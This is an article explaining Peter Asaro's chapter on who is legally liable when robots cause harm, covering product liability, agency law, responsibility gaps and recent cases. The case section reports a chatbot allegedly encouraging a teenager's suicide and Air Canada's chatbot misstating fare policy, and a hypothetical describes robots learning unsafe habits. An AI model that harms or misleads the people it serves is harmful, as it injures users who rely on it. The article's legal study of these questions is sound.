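# Peter Asaro's "A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn" on Legal Liability for Robots

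## The chapter, its title and the legal ideas it relies on

"A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn: Legal Perspectives on Robotics" is a book chapter by the philosopher Peter Asaro about who is legally responsible when a robot injures a person or damages property. Asaro applies three existing bodies of law to that question. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. Agency law covers people who act on someone else's behalf, such as employees. Criminal law deals with guilt and punishment.

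The chapter fills pages 169 to 186 of *Robot Ethics*, a collection that Lin, Abney and Bekey (2012) edited for MIT Press. The book came out in December 2011, but library catalogues date it 2012, and Asaro cites his chapter as 2011. The chapter is the eleventh of 22 in the table of contents that accompanies Lin's *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press*. It sits in a short part on law, between Richard O'Meara's assessment of how robotics is governed and Ryan Calo's chapter on privacy. After covering military robots, the editors turn to law and policy as another way to get people to use such machines ethically.

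That route suited Asaro, who helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group concerned with autonomous weapons. He teaches media studies at The New School in New York. His faculty page, The New School's *Peter Asaro*, also lists technical work, including robot vision and the language interface of the Wolfram Alpha search engine. He is most troubled by cases involving what he later called autonomous artificial agents, which are robots or programs that act in the world without a person directing each act and may behave in ways even their makers cannot predict.

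### The joke in the title

The title reworks an old joke about corporations. Lawyers credit it to Edward Thurlow (1731–1806), who headed the courts as Lord Chancellor of Great Britain. In the familiar wording, Thurlow asks why anyone would expect a corporation to have a conscience when it has "no soul to be ...".

It is doubtful that Thurlow ever said it. Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Corporations* (2022) traces that wording to a history of Europe by Archibald Alison, published in 1852, 46 years after Thurlow's death. John Poynder had printed a drier version in 1844, in which corporations "have neither bodies to be punished, nor souls to be condemned" and so do as they like. *No body to incarcerate* (2025), a blog post on the history of the saying, adds that Poynder gave his source only as "Miscellaneous", a label he used for half-remembered reading and for material that might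 be original. The blogger still prefers Poynder's version because he was a serious collector of quotations and his life overlapped with Thurlow's. That preference is reasonable, but those facts are weak evidence that Thurlow said it.

The joke has lasted because the legal difficulty behind it is real. Criminal punishment developed for human beings, who can feel pain and shame. Companies can feel neither, yet courts convict them of crimes. Wright, a judge in Ohio, quoted Thurlow to explain why sanctions against corporate crime are so hard to enforce. The law professor John Coffee took the title of his long *Michigan Law Review* article, *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981), from the joke. In it, he argued for punishing both the firm and the managers who made the decision. Jerry Kaplan, writing in *Fortune* (2015), applied the joke to machines, saying that anyone who wonders how to discipline a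 computer that has committed a crime should look at how courts treat corporations.

Asaro changes half of the old saying, because a robot does have a body. Its owner can kick it, and a court could order the police to lock it up or crush it. It still has no soul, which here means whatever makes a wrongdoer a fit object of blame, such as a mind that can intend harm and understand why it is being punished. The title therefore conveys much of Asaro's view of punishment. It fits a warehouse robot better than software, because when a program runs in many copies, even the body is hard to identify. In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Asaro (2016) wondered whether the offender would be one copy or all of them.

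### Why Asaro starts from law

Asaro does not begin with moral theory, for reasons he had explained some years earlier in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (Asaro, 2006). That paper separated three things that people mean by ethics in robotics: the ethical rules that engineers build into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and how people ought to treat robots. Asaro wanted one framework for all three, and proposed treating robots as parts of socio-technical systems, in which people and machines produce results together. He borrowed an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who responds to the American gun lobby's slogan that people kill people and guns do not by saying that people with guns do the killing.

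Asaro thought lawyers had more practice than moral philosophers at dividing up responsibility when several people and a machine together cause harm. Philosophers have no moral theory that they all accept, while courts settle questions of responsibility every day and, in his judgement, do it fairly well. He predicted that engineers would probably first feel compelled to build ethical robots because the law required it, so legal rules would shape the technical solutions whatever philosophers concluded. He thought a robot ethic should above all prevent robots from doing harm, and should also stop people from unjustly escaping responsibility for what they do through robots.

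Asaro made the same case in "Robots and Responsibility from a Legal Perspective", a short paper for a 2007 workshop on robot ethics in Rome. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo quotes its central claim that, because law already has a working account of who acts and who is responsible, people can take up the ethical problems of robots before philosophers settle on a moral theory. Pagallo agrees that law is a good place to start, but disagrees with Asaro about how much of the existing framework will survive. He thinks responsibility for a robot's behaviour is a new kind of responsibility for the behaviour of others, and that lawyers will have to rethink their categories with help from the debate in ethics.

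History mostly supports Asaro here. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, cites the philosopher John Dewey's 1926 observation that courts and legislators do their work without agreeing on what a person is, "sometimes without any conception or theory at all". Judges have handled a century of corporate litigation this way, so they can presumably make a start on robots. But Pagallo's doubt applies wherever the existing rules give no answer, or an answer that nobody can defend. Someone then has to choose a new rule, and precedent alone is not enough to decide which. Asaro concedes part of this, since he distinguishes moral from legal responsibility and claims only that law is an excellent starting point.

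### Liability, fault and legal persons

Liability is legal responsibility for a harm. Under civil liability, one party compensates another. In the standard example, which Christina Mulligan gives in *Revenge Against Robots* (2018), a pedestrian hit by a car can sue the driver for medical bills, lost wages, and pain and suffering. Under criminal liability, the state prosecutes and punishes. If the driver hit the pedestrian on purpose, he may go to prison even if the pedestrian never seeks compensation.

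Most civil claims of this kind are based on negligence, a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken against a foreseeable harm. A shopkeeper who mops the floor and puts out no warning sign is negligent towards the customer who slips. A harm is foreseeable if the person knew of the danger or ought to have known. A toy maker, for example, can foresee that a toddler will swallow a loose button. Asaro explains that with manufacturers, courts consider whether the company knew of the problem, whether a reasonable person would have foreseen it, and whether standard industry practice would have revealed it. These tests all depend on what somebody could have known beforehand, so they are harder to apply to a machine that goes on learning after its sale.

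Under strict liability, a person can be liable without being at fault. Anyone who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does if it escapes, however good the cage was, because people expect an escaped tiger to hurt someone. The rules are usually less strict for the owner of a placid family dog.

Most crimes require mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", which means intent, recklessness or a similar mental state. A diner who takes a stranger's umbrella, honestly believing it is her own, is not a thief. Using a robot does not remove the user's guilty mind. Gless, Silverman and Weigend, in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, hold that people who knowingly use a robot to hurt others commit an intentional crime. Mens rea is harder to apply when a robot does something that no human intended.

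A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Human beings qualify by being human, while companies qualify because legislators have allowed them to. A bakery company, rather than the baker who founded it, therefore owns the ovens and can sue the miller over bad flour. Corporations can typically also make contracts, run up debts and be guilty of crimes. Chesterman lists stranger examples, among them temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the whole ecosystem of Ecuador. Legal persons don't all have the same rights and duties, and Ecuador's ecosystem has rights but no duties. A legislature could in principle add robots. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, judges that most legal systems could give an AI system legal personality, but that none has to and for now none should.

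### Causal, legal and moral agency

The word "agent" is confusing here because it has several meanings. In agency law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, as an estate agent acts for the seller of a house. Asaro also uses "agency" more broadly and distinguishes three senses. A causal agent produces effects in the world. A legal agent is legally responsible for what it does. A moral agent is morally responsible, which for Asaro requires the ability to make choices using some system of ethics.

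| | Causal agent | Legal agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling tree | Yes | No | No |
| Corporation | Yes, through its staff and equipment | Yes | Disputed |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot | Yes | No | No, on Asaro's view |

If a tree falls on a parked car, the tree is not liable, but the landowner may be if they ignored obvious rot, because they had a choice. An adult who smashes the same car with a hammer is an agent in all three senses. Some theorists regard the corporation as a moral person in its own right, a view less favoured by judges and legislators, but a corporation can be a legal agent without that dispute being settled. This is why people who want to make robots answerable in law find the corporation an attractive model, and why Asaro needs a reason to resist the comparison. One reason he could give, which Chesterman gives in his 2026 chapter, is that a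 corporation's decisions ultimately trace back to human beings, whereas an AI system may act in ways that are opaque even to its creators.

The robot has the same three answers in the table as the tree, which seems odd because a robot chooses between courses of action and a tree does not. Asaro's 2006 paper deals with this by treating moral agency as a matter of degree. Children are in the middle, since they cannot sign contracts and adults do not hold them fully responsible for what they do. Robots could move along the same scale. At the low end, a robot makes decisions that matter morally but does not use moral reasoning to reach them, and it could even choose at random. Further up, designers give the robot ethical principles to apply, as with a hospital machine that must ration scarce drugs by need. Higher still, the robot learns new ethical lessons for itself, which Asaro thought was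 already possible in a rudimentary form in 2006. He would still not call that robot a full moral agent. Full agency might require consciousness, self-awareness, or the ability to feel pain or fear death.

He also saw a danger in moving a robot up the scale too soon. If people treat the machine as the responsible party, its designers and users can avoid responsibility for what they do through it. The worry applies to legal agency as much as to moral agency, and it recurs throughout Asaro's writing on liability.

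### The argument in five steps

Put together from the chapter and from the papers Asaro wrote before and after it, the argument goes as follows.

1. A robot is a product. If it hurts someone because its maker designed or built it badly, the maker can be made to pay under rules that already exist. Asaro later told a journalist, in remarks that appear in Stanford CIS's *Legal Issues with Robots*, that product liability for the most part applies to robots "as it always has".
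2. Some robots also act for someone, much as an employee does. An employer usually pays for the damage an employee causes while doing the job, and agency law could make a robot's owner or user pay on the same footing.
3. That rule has a limit. If a driver takes the delivery truck to visit a friend, which lawyers call a frolic, the employer is no longer liable and the driver is. A robot that strays from its task cannot take the driver's place, because it is not a legal person, and so there may be nobody who answers for the harm. Treating the robot as a fictitious person, like a corporation, does not really solve the problem.
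4. Criminal law cannot fill the space either. Most crimes require a guilty mind, and punishment is supposed to give wrongdoers what they deserve, reform them or deter them. A robot offers a body to kick, and it is unclear what kicking it would achieve.
5. Responsibility therefore has to stay with the people and companies that make and use robots, and lawmakers need to find ways of keeping it there as the machines become harder to predict.

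## Robots as products: when the maker pays

Courts were treating robots as products long before Asaro wrote about them. In 1979 a one-ton industrial arm struck Robert Williams on the head and killed him, the first known death of its kind. According to The Robot Report, a jury awarded his family $10 million against the manufacturer. Asaro expects product liability law to handle most robots, and he told *Communications of the ACM* that it applies to them much as it always has. He added that some cases would be hard and that courts would set new precedents in deciding them. Many companies were nervous about selling robots until that happened, and Google in particular was pressing for legal limits on its liability.

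### How a product claim works

The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Lawyers recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect occurs when one item departs from the maker's design, like a lemonade bottle with a crack in it. A design defect affects every item, like a heater so top-heavy that a passing dog can tip it over. The third kind is a failure to warn, as when the label on a bathroom cleaner doesn't say that mixing it with bleach produces poisonous gas.

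What the maker knew matters more for some defects than for others. Liability for a manufacturing defect is strict, so the lemonade company pays for the cracked bottle however carefully it inspected the glass. For defects in design and warnings, American courts usually consider whether the maker could have foreseen the danger and whether a reasonable change would have avoided it, which is close to a negligence test. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, rejects the idea that moving to strict product liability would spare victims from having to prove fault, and calls strict product liability a "zombie regime".

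### A household robot injures a visitor

Suppose a household robot drops a full kettle on a guest's foot because a joint in its wrist was cracked when it left the factory. The crack is a manufacturing defect because it departs from the maker's design, and it caused the injury. The maker must therefore pay, as it would if any other product had injured someone in this way.

Now suppose the robot has no faulty parts. The family move quickly, and over several months the robot has learned that people in the hallway get out of its way, so it no longer slows down for them. A visitor who walks with a stick can't move in time, and the robot knocks her over. She can't prove a manufacturing defect, because the robot left the factory in the same condition as every other. To prove a design defect, she must show that the maker could have foreseen the danger, and the maker will reply that the robot learned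 the habit in a hallway its engineers never saw. The maker will give the same reply to a claim for failure to warn, since a company can warn only of dangers it knows or should know about.

So the claim fails on foreseeability. Causation also becomes harder to prove, because the visitor has to connect her injury to the maker's design and not just to the robot's months with the family. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) gives a similar example of a robot that adapts to the children it works with and injures one of them. A court might ordinarily infer a defect from the injury itself, but that inference becomes doubtful if the robot's behaviour has changed in use, and it is difficult to show how far the change explains the harm.

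Asaro sees the difficulty in learning that continues after a robot is sold. Engineers can analyse and test what it learned beforehand, as they would any other machine, but its later behaviour depends on new data that neither designers nor users can predict or control. He thinks the law could handle unpredictability alone by holding liable whoever introduced it, but it becomes much harder to deal with when the machine also acts without a legally responsible person directing it. Karnow (2013), in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, also treats foreseeability as central to liability for injuries, and judges that the traditional theories are probably insufficient for autonomous robots.

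However, the maker's defence in the hallway case depends on describing the danger very narrowly, as this robot ceasing to slow down in this hallway, which nobody could have foreseen. Any competent engineer could foresee the more general danger that a heavy machine which learns from people might learn to move unsafely around them. If the danger is described this way, the design defect is the lack of a speed limit that learning could not override, and the visitor has a good claim. The narrow description becomes more plausible as the robot's tasks become more open-ended, because designers then have no short list of limits that would rule out every serious harm.

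### Three remedies and Asaro's objections

Asaro wants a liability system that compensates injured people adequately without discouraging useful inventions. He also thinks it is unjust to make people liable unless they can understand the risk and have some means of controlling it. He considers three existing arrangements and doubts that any of them is enough.

Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the full sum from any one party at fault, usually the richest. If a small firm sold the family an add-on that contributed to the hallway accident, the visitor could still recover everything from the robot's manufacturer. Asaro accepts that this works well when a large company or a government can pay. But he objects that manufacturers would protect themselves by preventing customers from modifying their robots, which would hurt hobbyists and open-source developers. Those developers could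 rarely afford to compensate anyone they injured, including people who never chose to use their products.

Asaro discusses a proposal to class certain advanced robots as wild animals and others as domesticated ones. Strict liability would apply to the wild class, as it does to escaped tigers. He objects that someone would have to decide when a robot counts as tame, and whether it has stayed tame. The person the law makes liable may not know how far the robot can change itself. Companies facing a large and uncertain risk might avoid the technology or go out of business.

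With pooled insurance, many owners or makers pay premiums into a fund that compensates victims. But actuaries need to estimate how often the robots will cause harm and how bad it will be. Asaro thinks this would take expertise and probably some way of forcing the robots to behave predictably, which is missing. Even then, a catastrophe could cost more than the fund can pay. Rachum-Twaig (2020), in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, adds that robots operate across legal borders, which makes compulsory insurance harder to organise.

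Any of these arrangements could get the visitor paid, so Asaro's objections are mainly about cost and fairness to whoever pays. He doesn't estimate how much invention would be lost. He concedes that strict liability might work where profits are high enough to cover the risk, and gives trading algorithms, self-driving cars and medical robots as examples. The insurance objection is strongest for a new machine. Once 50,000 hallway robots have been in use for a few years, an insurer can set premiums from their accident record without predicting what any one of them will do, although a software update could make that record a poor guide.

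### Can product law adapt?

White and Baum (2017), in *Liability Law for Present and Future Robotics Technology*, are more confident than Asaro that liability law can handle current and near-future robots. They make exceptions for robots advanced enough to merit legal personhood and for those that could cause a global catastrophe. Their chapter appeared in *Robot Ethics 2.0*, the successor to the collection that contains Asaro's. Hubbard (2014), in *Sophisticated Robots*, finds that existing injury law balances innovation and liability well enough and needs no fundamental change. Bertolini (2016), in *Robots as Products*, also treats robots as products. He points out that Robolaw, a European research project, began by describing legal principles and norms that would apply to robots without further adaptation.

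Asaro agrees with these writers that most robots fit the existing rules. They disagree about how soon machines that learn in use will stop fitting, and whether the courts can stretch the rules to cover them. Casey proposes reviving an old doctrine of negligence, *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It allows a court to infer carelessness from the accident. A pedestrian hit by a barrel of flour that rolls out of a warehouse window, for example, doesn't have to find out which worker let go of it. The hallway visitor would benefit from the same inference if the court agreed that household robots do not normally knock people over unless somebody has been careless.

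Rachum-Twaig thinks that negligence, strict liability and insurance all fit learning robots badly, and suggests adding some fixed duties. Companies would have to monitor their robots, build in an emergency brake, and keep supporting and patching them. A court would presume a company negligent if it failed in any of these duties; otherwise, the victim would have to prove negligence in the usual way. This seems the most useful of the proposals for the hallway case, because it gives the maker something definite to do about a danger it cannot describe in advance. If a maker received reports of robots speeding up and sent out no patch, the court would presume it negligent.

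### American cases since 2025

The largest recent test concerned Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, but in August 2025 a federal jury put 33% of the blame on the company. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the award was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

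The plaintiffs relied on ordinary design defects. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* identifies the two main ones: Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, and it did not adequately check whether drivers were paying attention. Neither defect involves a car learning after its sale, so the verdict supports Asaro's view that product law covers most present robots but does not test his worry about learning. In the magazine interview, Asaro also said it can be hard to tell who is at fault when a driver and an automated car are both involved in an accident. The verdict bears on this difficulty because a jury can divide the blame.

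Asaro's worry about innovation has come up in the appeal. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) that in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $128 million. They argued that excessive punitive awards hold back inventions that benefit society.

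A second Florida case dealt with software that has no body. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot on the Character.AI app had encouraged him and that the app's design was defective. Character Technologies argued that strict product liability could not apply because software is not a tangible good. In May 2025 the court refused to dismiss the claim. Winston & Strawn explain that the court treated the app as a product where the defect lies in its design, but not where it lies in the ideas or expressions within the app. That distinction could matter a good deal for chatbots, since much of the harm they can do comes through the text they produce. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, before any jury had considered whether the design was defective. Fortune (2026) found no admission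 of liability in the court filings.

### Learning after sale in the new European directive

The European Union's revised product liability rules explicitly address products that learn. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the effect on the product of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire ..." after its sale.

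This helps the visitor in the hallway much more than asking what the maker could foresee. People can reasonably expect a household robot not to run into guests, whatever it has picked up from the family. She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult and she can show that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it, and the maker then has to rebut the presumption.

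The maker can ordinarily avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence is not available if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, within the maker's control. A maker that can still send updates to the robot has that control. An old robot that learns offline and can no longer receive updates is a harder case. Its maker could say that the dangerous habit developed after the sale, and the visitor would have to answer that the defect was the robot's unrestricted ability to learn, present from the start.

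Asaro's problem remains in one other defence. The maker is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under the maker's control. This is hard to prove. Under the older European rules, the test was the knowledge of the entire industry, not just one manufacturer's, as *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures* (2020) explains. The outcome may again depend on whether the court treats the defect as the particular habit, which nobody could have found, or as the unsafe learning, which engineers know about. It may also depend on the country, since Finland will continue to exclude this defence while Germany keeps it with an exception for genetic engineering, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

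The directive also uses joint and several liability, but it softens the effect on small developers that worried Asaro. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can also agree with that firm not to recover a victim's compensation from it. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. With less than four months left, Reed Smith counted three that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve more that had drafts.

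These rules compensate people for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property and data, but not for damage to property used only for work. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled some of the gaps, but the European Commission withdrew it. Members of the European Parliament are now divided over whether to bring such rules back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member's reply to the argument that liability rules hold back innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed debate to recent incidents with AI agents, some of which happened during testing, before commercial deployment. A company facing a product claim over an incident during testing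 could defend itself by proving that it had not yet put the agent on the market or into service.

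## Robots as agents acting for someone, and harms for which no one answers

In a product liability claim, the victim sues the company that made the robot. Under agency law, the victim may also be able to sue the person or business the robot was working for.

The agent works under the principal's control by agreement, and what the agent does can bind the principal. If a restaurant's buyer orders 40 kilos of cod, the restaurant owes the fishmonger. Similarly, when an employee carelessly hurts someone at work, the employer has to pay, even if it chose, trained and supervised that employee well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, sets out its three requirements: somebody committed a civil wrong, that person was an employee and not an independent contractor, and the wrong happened in the course of the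 job. The victim can sue the employee too, and an employer who pays typically has a right to recover the money from the employee.

Asaro applied this idea to robots in his 2007 workshop paper. A passage from it, which Pagallo (2011) quotes in *Killers, fridges, and slaves*, places legal responsibility for a robot's actions on whoever gives it permission to act for them. Asaro noted that this burden might put people off owning robots, and that companies that designed robots badly might avoid paying their share.

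### When the robot leaves its route

In Asaro's delivery-truck example, the employer is not liable for what the driver does on a frolic, or private trip. Lawyers distinguish a frolic from a detour, a smaller departure from the job for which the employer is still liable. A driver who goes two streets out of the way for a coffee is probably on a detour.

Suppose a pharmacy delivers prescriptions with a wheeled robot. If the robot runs into a pedestrian while making deliveries, and the law treats it like an employee, the pharmacy is liable. But the robot has learned that a shopping centre two miles away has smooth floors and a charging point. One afternoon it goes there after its last delivery and knocks over a shopper. The pharmacy argues that the robot was no longer working for it. A human driver would then be liable in the pharmacy's place, but the robot is not a legal person, so the shopper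 cannot sue it. The maker argues that nobody could have foreseen the trip. Chinen's (2016) *The Co-Evolution of Autonomous Machines and Legal Responsibility* reports a warning from Asaro's chapter that it will be hard to tell whether a manufacturer took proper care over a robot's design. If both companies' arguments succeed, the shopper has to pay her own hospital bill.

In practice, the shopper may recover nothing in the human case either, because a driver on a frolic may have no savings or insurance. But she would still have a claim against the driver, and a court could find that he had wronged her.

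The pharmacy's argument is also weaker than it looks. Employers escape liability for a frolic because the employee was pursuing his own ends. The robot had no such ends, and went to the shopping centre because of something it learned while working for the pharmacy. Huberman argues more generally that such machines have no interests of their own and act only for the purposes of the people who deploy them. A court could therefore decide that a robot cannot go on a frolic. The owner would then be liable for every harm the robot carelessly caused, however far it had strayed, which is the heavy burden that worried Asaro in 2007.

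### Children, animals and slaves

Asaro also compares robots with children. Parents may be liable for what a small child does, but usually not for what their adult children do, since by then the children have learned enough to answer for themselves. In his 2006 paper, he imagined a robot developing so far that its designers, like the parents of an adult, were no longer responsible for it. A grown child takes over responsibility from the parents, but a robot might outgrow its maker's control without becoming able to do the same. The comparison therefore explains how there could be harms for which no one is responsible, but it does not solve that problem.

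Asaro questions the comparison of robots with wild and domesticated animals, which comes from Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu. In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Lior also objects that classing some AI systems as wild would be arbitrary, since all have been trained for some human task and are in a sense domesticated. Lior adds that animals are unpredictable because they have needs and desires apart from any use people make of them.

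Andrew Katz suggested comparing autonomous agents to slaves in 2008. Under Roman law a slave was a thing, with no rights or duties, yet could make decisions that changed the master's legal position. Katz thought the same was true of software that trades for its owner, and added, "Like a slave, an autonomous agent is capable of doing harm."

Pagallo develops the comparison through the *peculium*, money or property that the head of a Roman household let a slave manage. The slave could run a business with it, although it still belonged to the master. The master's liability was usually limited to the value of the fund, and people who traded with the slave knew there was a fund to pay them from. If a modern owner put €5,000 behind a purchasing program, a seller could claim up to that amount but could not take the owner's other assets, such as a house. In *Contracts*, a later book chapter, Pagallo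 proposes such a "digital peculium" for trading robots, whose owners might otherwise face financial ruin.

This works best for people who choose to deal with the machine and can check the size of the fund first, but the shopper made no such choice. Pagallo suggests that the owner's liability for accidents might also be limited to the value of the fund, plus any compulsory insurance, but the victim would then bear any loss above that limit. Pagallo himself objects in a conference abstract that Roman law was much more complex than writers on robotics usually suppose, and that the analogy takes too human-centred a view of machines.

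The choice of analogy matters because it determines which defences the robot's owner has. In Pagallo's account, parents can avoid liability by proving that they could not have prevented what the child did, while an animal's owner has to prove that a chance event intervened. Employers often have neither defence if the employee was doing the job. The pharmacy would have a good defence under the rule for parents, since it did not know that the robot had information about the shopping centre. Pagallo expects the law to use different rules for different kinds of robot.

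### Asaro's two conditions

Asaro's 2016 paper states the gap most clearly. He calls it the liability problem, which is how to keep holding people legally liable for machines that act more and more independently. He separates it from the responsibility problem, which is how to get people to accept moral responsibility for the machines they make and use. Greater autonomy weakens two safeguards that helped with both problems when people controlled machines directly. An operator could stop a machine before it did much damage, and lawmakers could influence what machines did by regulating the operator.

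In Asaro's view, the trouble arises when a machine both behaves in ways its makers and users cannot predict and is not legally answerable for what it does. He contrasts such a machine with a hammer. The hammer's maker cannot know that a buyer will hit somebody with it, but the buyer is a legal agent and will answer for the attack. Similarly, a car's owner has to replace worn brake pads and the mechanic has to fit them properly, while the manufacturer need only tell owners what servicing the car needs. Where such products might surprise their makers, there is usually a person who made a choice.

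That is why Asaro thinks the law could manage unpredictability if it were the only condition present. He does not say the same of the other condition, acting without direction, but it follows from his account of foreseeability. An automatic gate that closes every evening at six acts without direction and is not answerable for anything. If it crushes a child's hand, the installer is liable because he or she could have foreseen the danger. The pharmacy's robot meets both conditions, because nobody predicted or chose the trip.

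Real examples are harder to find. Asaro mentions a shopping program, part of an art project, that bought illegal items on the dark web. This example illustrates the gap he describes poorly, since anyone who sends a program to shop there can foresee roughly what it will buy.

Andreas Matthias described a similar "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that the makers and operators of learning machines can no longer predict what the machines will do, and so cannot fairly bear moral responsibility or legal liability for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap. For Matthias, losing the ability to predict and control the machine is enough to create the gap. Asaro's version is narrower, since he thinks the law can cope with unpredictability as long as some legally answerable person is close enough to the harm. It is also more plausible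 as a description of law, because courts have long made employers pay for the unpredictable acts of their staff.

Asaro sees four courses open to lawmakers:

- **Precautionary:** prohibit autonomous agents because of the risk, and lose the useful ones too.
- **Permissive:** allow them without any better rules and let society absorb the costs. Some victims would get nothing, and Asaro expects that the public would eventually turn against the technology.
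- **Heavy liability:** apply a scheme such as strict liability, which would confine innovation to profitable fields and large companies.
- **New concepts:** rethink agency, causation and responsibility for machines that act on their own.

Matthias's dilemma includes only the first two options. Asaro favours the fourth, but he admits that it is not yet clear how it would work, and in this paper he only frames the problem. He does not regard the third, strict liability, as a full solution because, like proposals to build mechanisms of accountability into complex systems, it deals with autonomy case by case without explaining what autonomy is.

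### Making the deployer answer

Samir Chopra and Laurence White set out the best-known agency-law approach in their book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). Asaro classifies it under the permissive option, which seems unfair because they propose rules about who bears the loss. According to Chinen, they rely on apparent authority for contracts. This rule binds a principal when its own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for it. A shop that puts an automated checkout on its website is bound by the sales the checkout makes, even though no employee knows about any particular sale. The customer bears the loss if their belief was unreasonable, for instance because a computer error had priced a television at a few dollars.

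For accidents, a self-driving car resembles a chauffeur, and its owner pays for harm it does while driving the owner somewhere. If the car leaves its task, which the law calls a "frolic", Chinen suggests that the victim could make a claim against the manufacturer for designing a car capable of doing so. That would also help the injured shopper, although she would again face the difficulties of a product claim. Another obstacle is technical, since the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, requires an agent to be a "person", and a robot is not one.

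Huberman addresses that obstacle by proposing a new category, the pure legal agent (a term from Chopra and White), which can make its deployer liable but has no rights or duties itself. A court would first compare the machine's outward behaviour with that of a reasonable person. If a self-driving car passes a stop sign and hits a pedestrian, it has behaved negligently only if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign. Nobody has to search the software for a defect. The court would then consider whether the harm was a characteristic risk of the task the machine was deployed to do.

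That second step deals with frolics. Huberman relies on *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), in which a drunken Coast Guard seaman turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock, for no apparent reason, and the ship fell against the dock and damaged it. Nobody had authorised this, and it did not serve the Coast Guard. The court still held the government liable, because a service whose sailors regularly cross a dry dock drunk creates a risk of that kind of damage. By the same reasoning, the pharmacy would probably have to pay the shopper, because a robot that travels among pedestrians creates a risk of knocking one over, in a shopping centre as much as on its route.

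Some harms would still escape liability. Huberman discusses a car that experiments with energy efficiency, starts its engine in a closed garage to recharge the battery, and kills someone with carbon monoxide. This may fall outside the risks of driving, in which case the deployer would not be vicariously liable. He also leaves open whether the deployer is the user, whose errands the machine runs, or the distributor, whose designers determined how it behaves. Until a court or legislature decides, the pharmacy and the manufacturer can each argue that the other is liable.

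Lior argues similarly but reaches a stricter result. She treats an AI system as a "judgment-proof" agent, one from which victims can never collect, and would hold its human principal strictly liable. She reasons that victims can do little to protect themselves, while the principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the machine. But she too finds the principal hard to identify when several people have some control over the system.

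These proposals seem to decide who pays without showing that the payer did anything wrong, but vicarious liability has never required the employer to be at fault. Chinen thinks liability by association fits uneasily with the law, and expects people to have less incentive to take care as they become less able to supervise their machines. Deciding who pays does close the gap for the shopper's hospital bill, provided that whoever is liable can afford it. The question of punishment remains, and so does Matthias's moral question, because the pharmacist may have done nothing that deserves blame.

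### Air Canada's chatbot and driverless cars

The idea that a machine could be legally responsible came up in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used the chatbot on the airline's website to ask about bereavement fares. He read in its reply that a passenger could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

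Air Canada's argument would have left responsibility with something that cannot pay, which is the gap Asaro describes. Rivers avoided this without using vicarious liability. He treated the chatbot as part of the website and found that the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate. Chopra and White's rule of apparent authority might have led to the same result. The case was easy, however, because any airline can foresee that a chatbot will sometimes get its fares wrong. It is also a small-claims decision, so it does not bind other courts.

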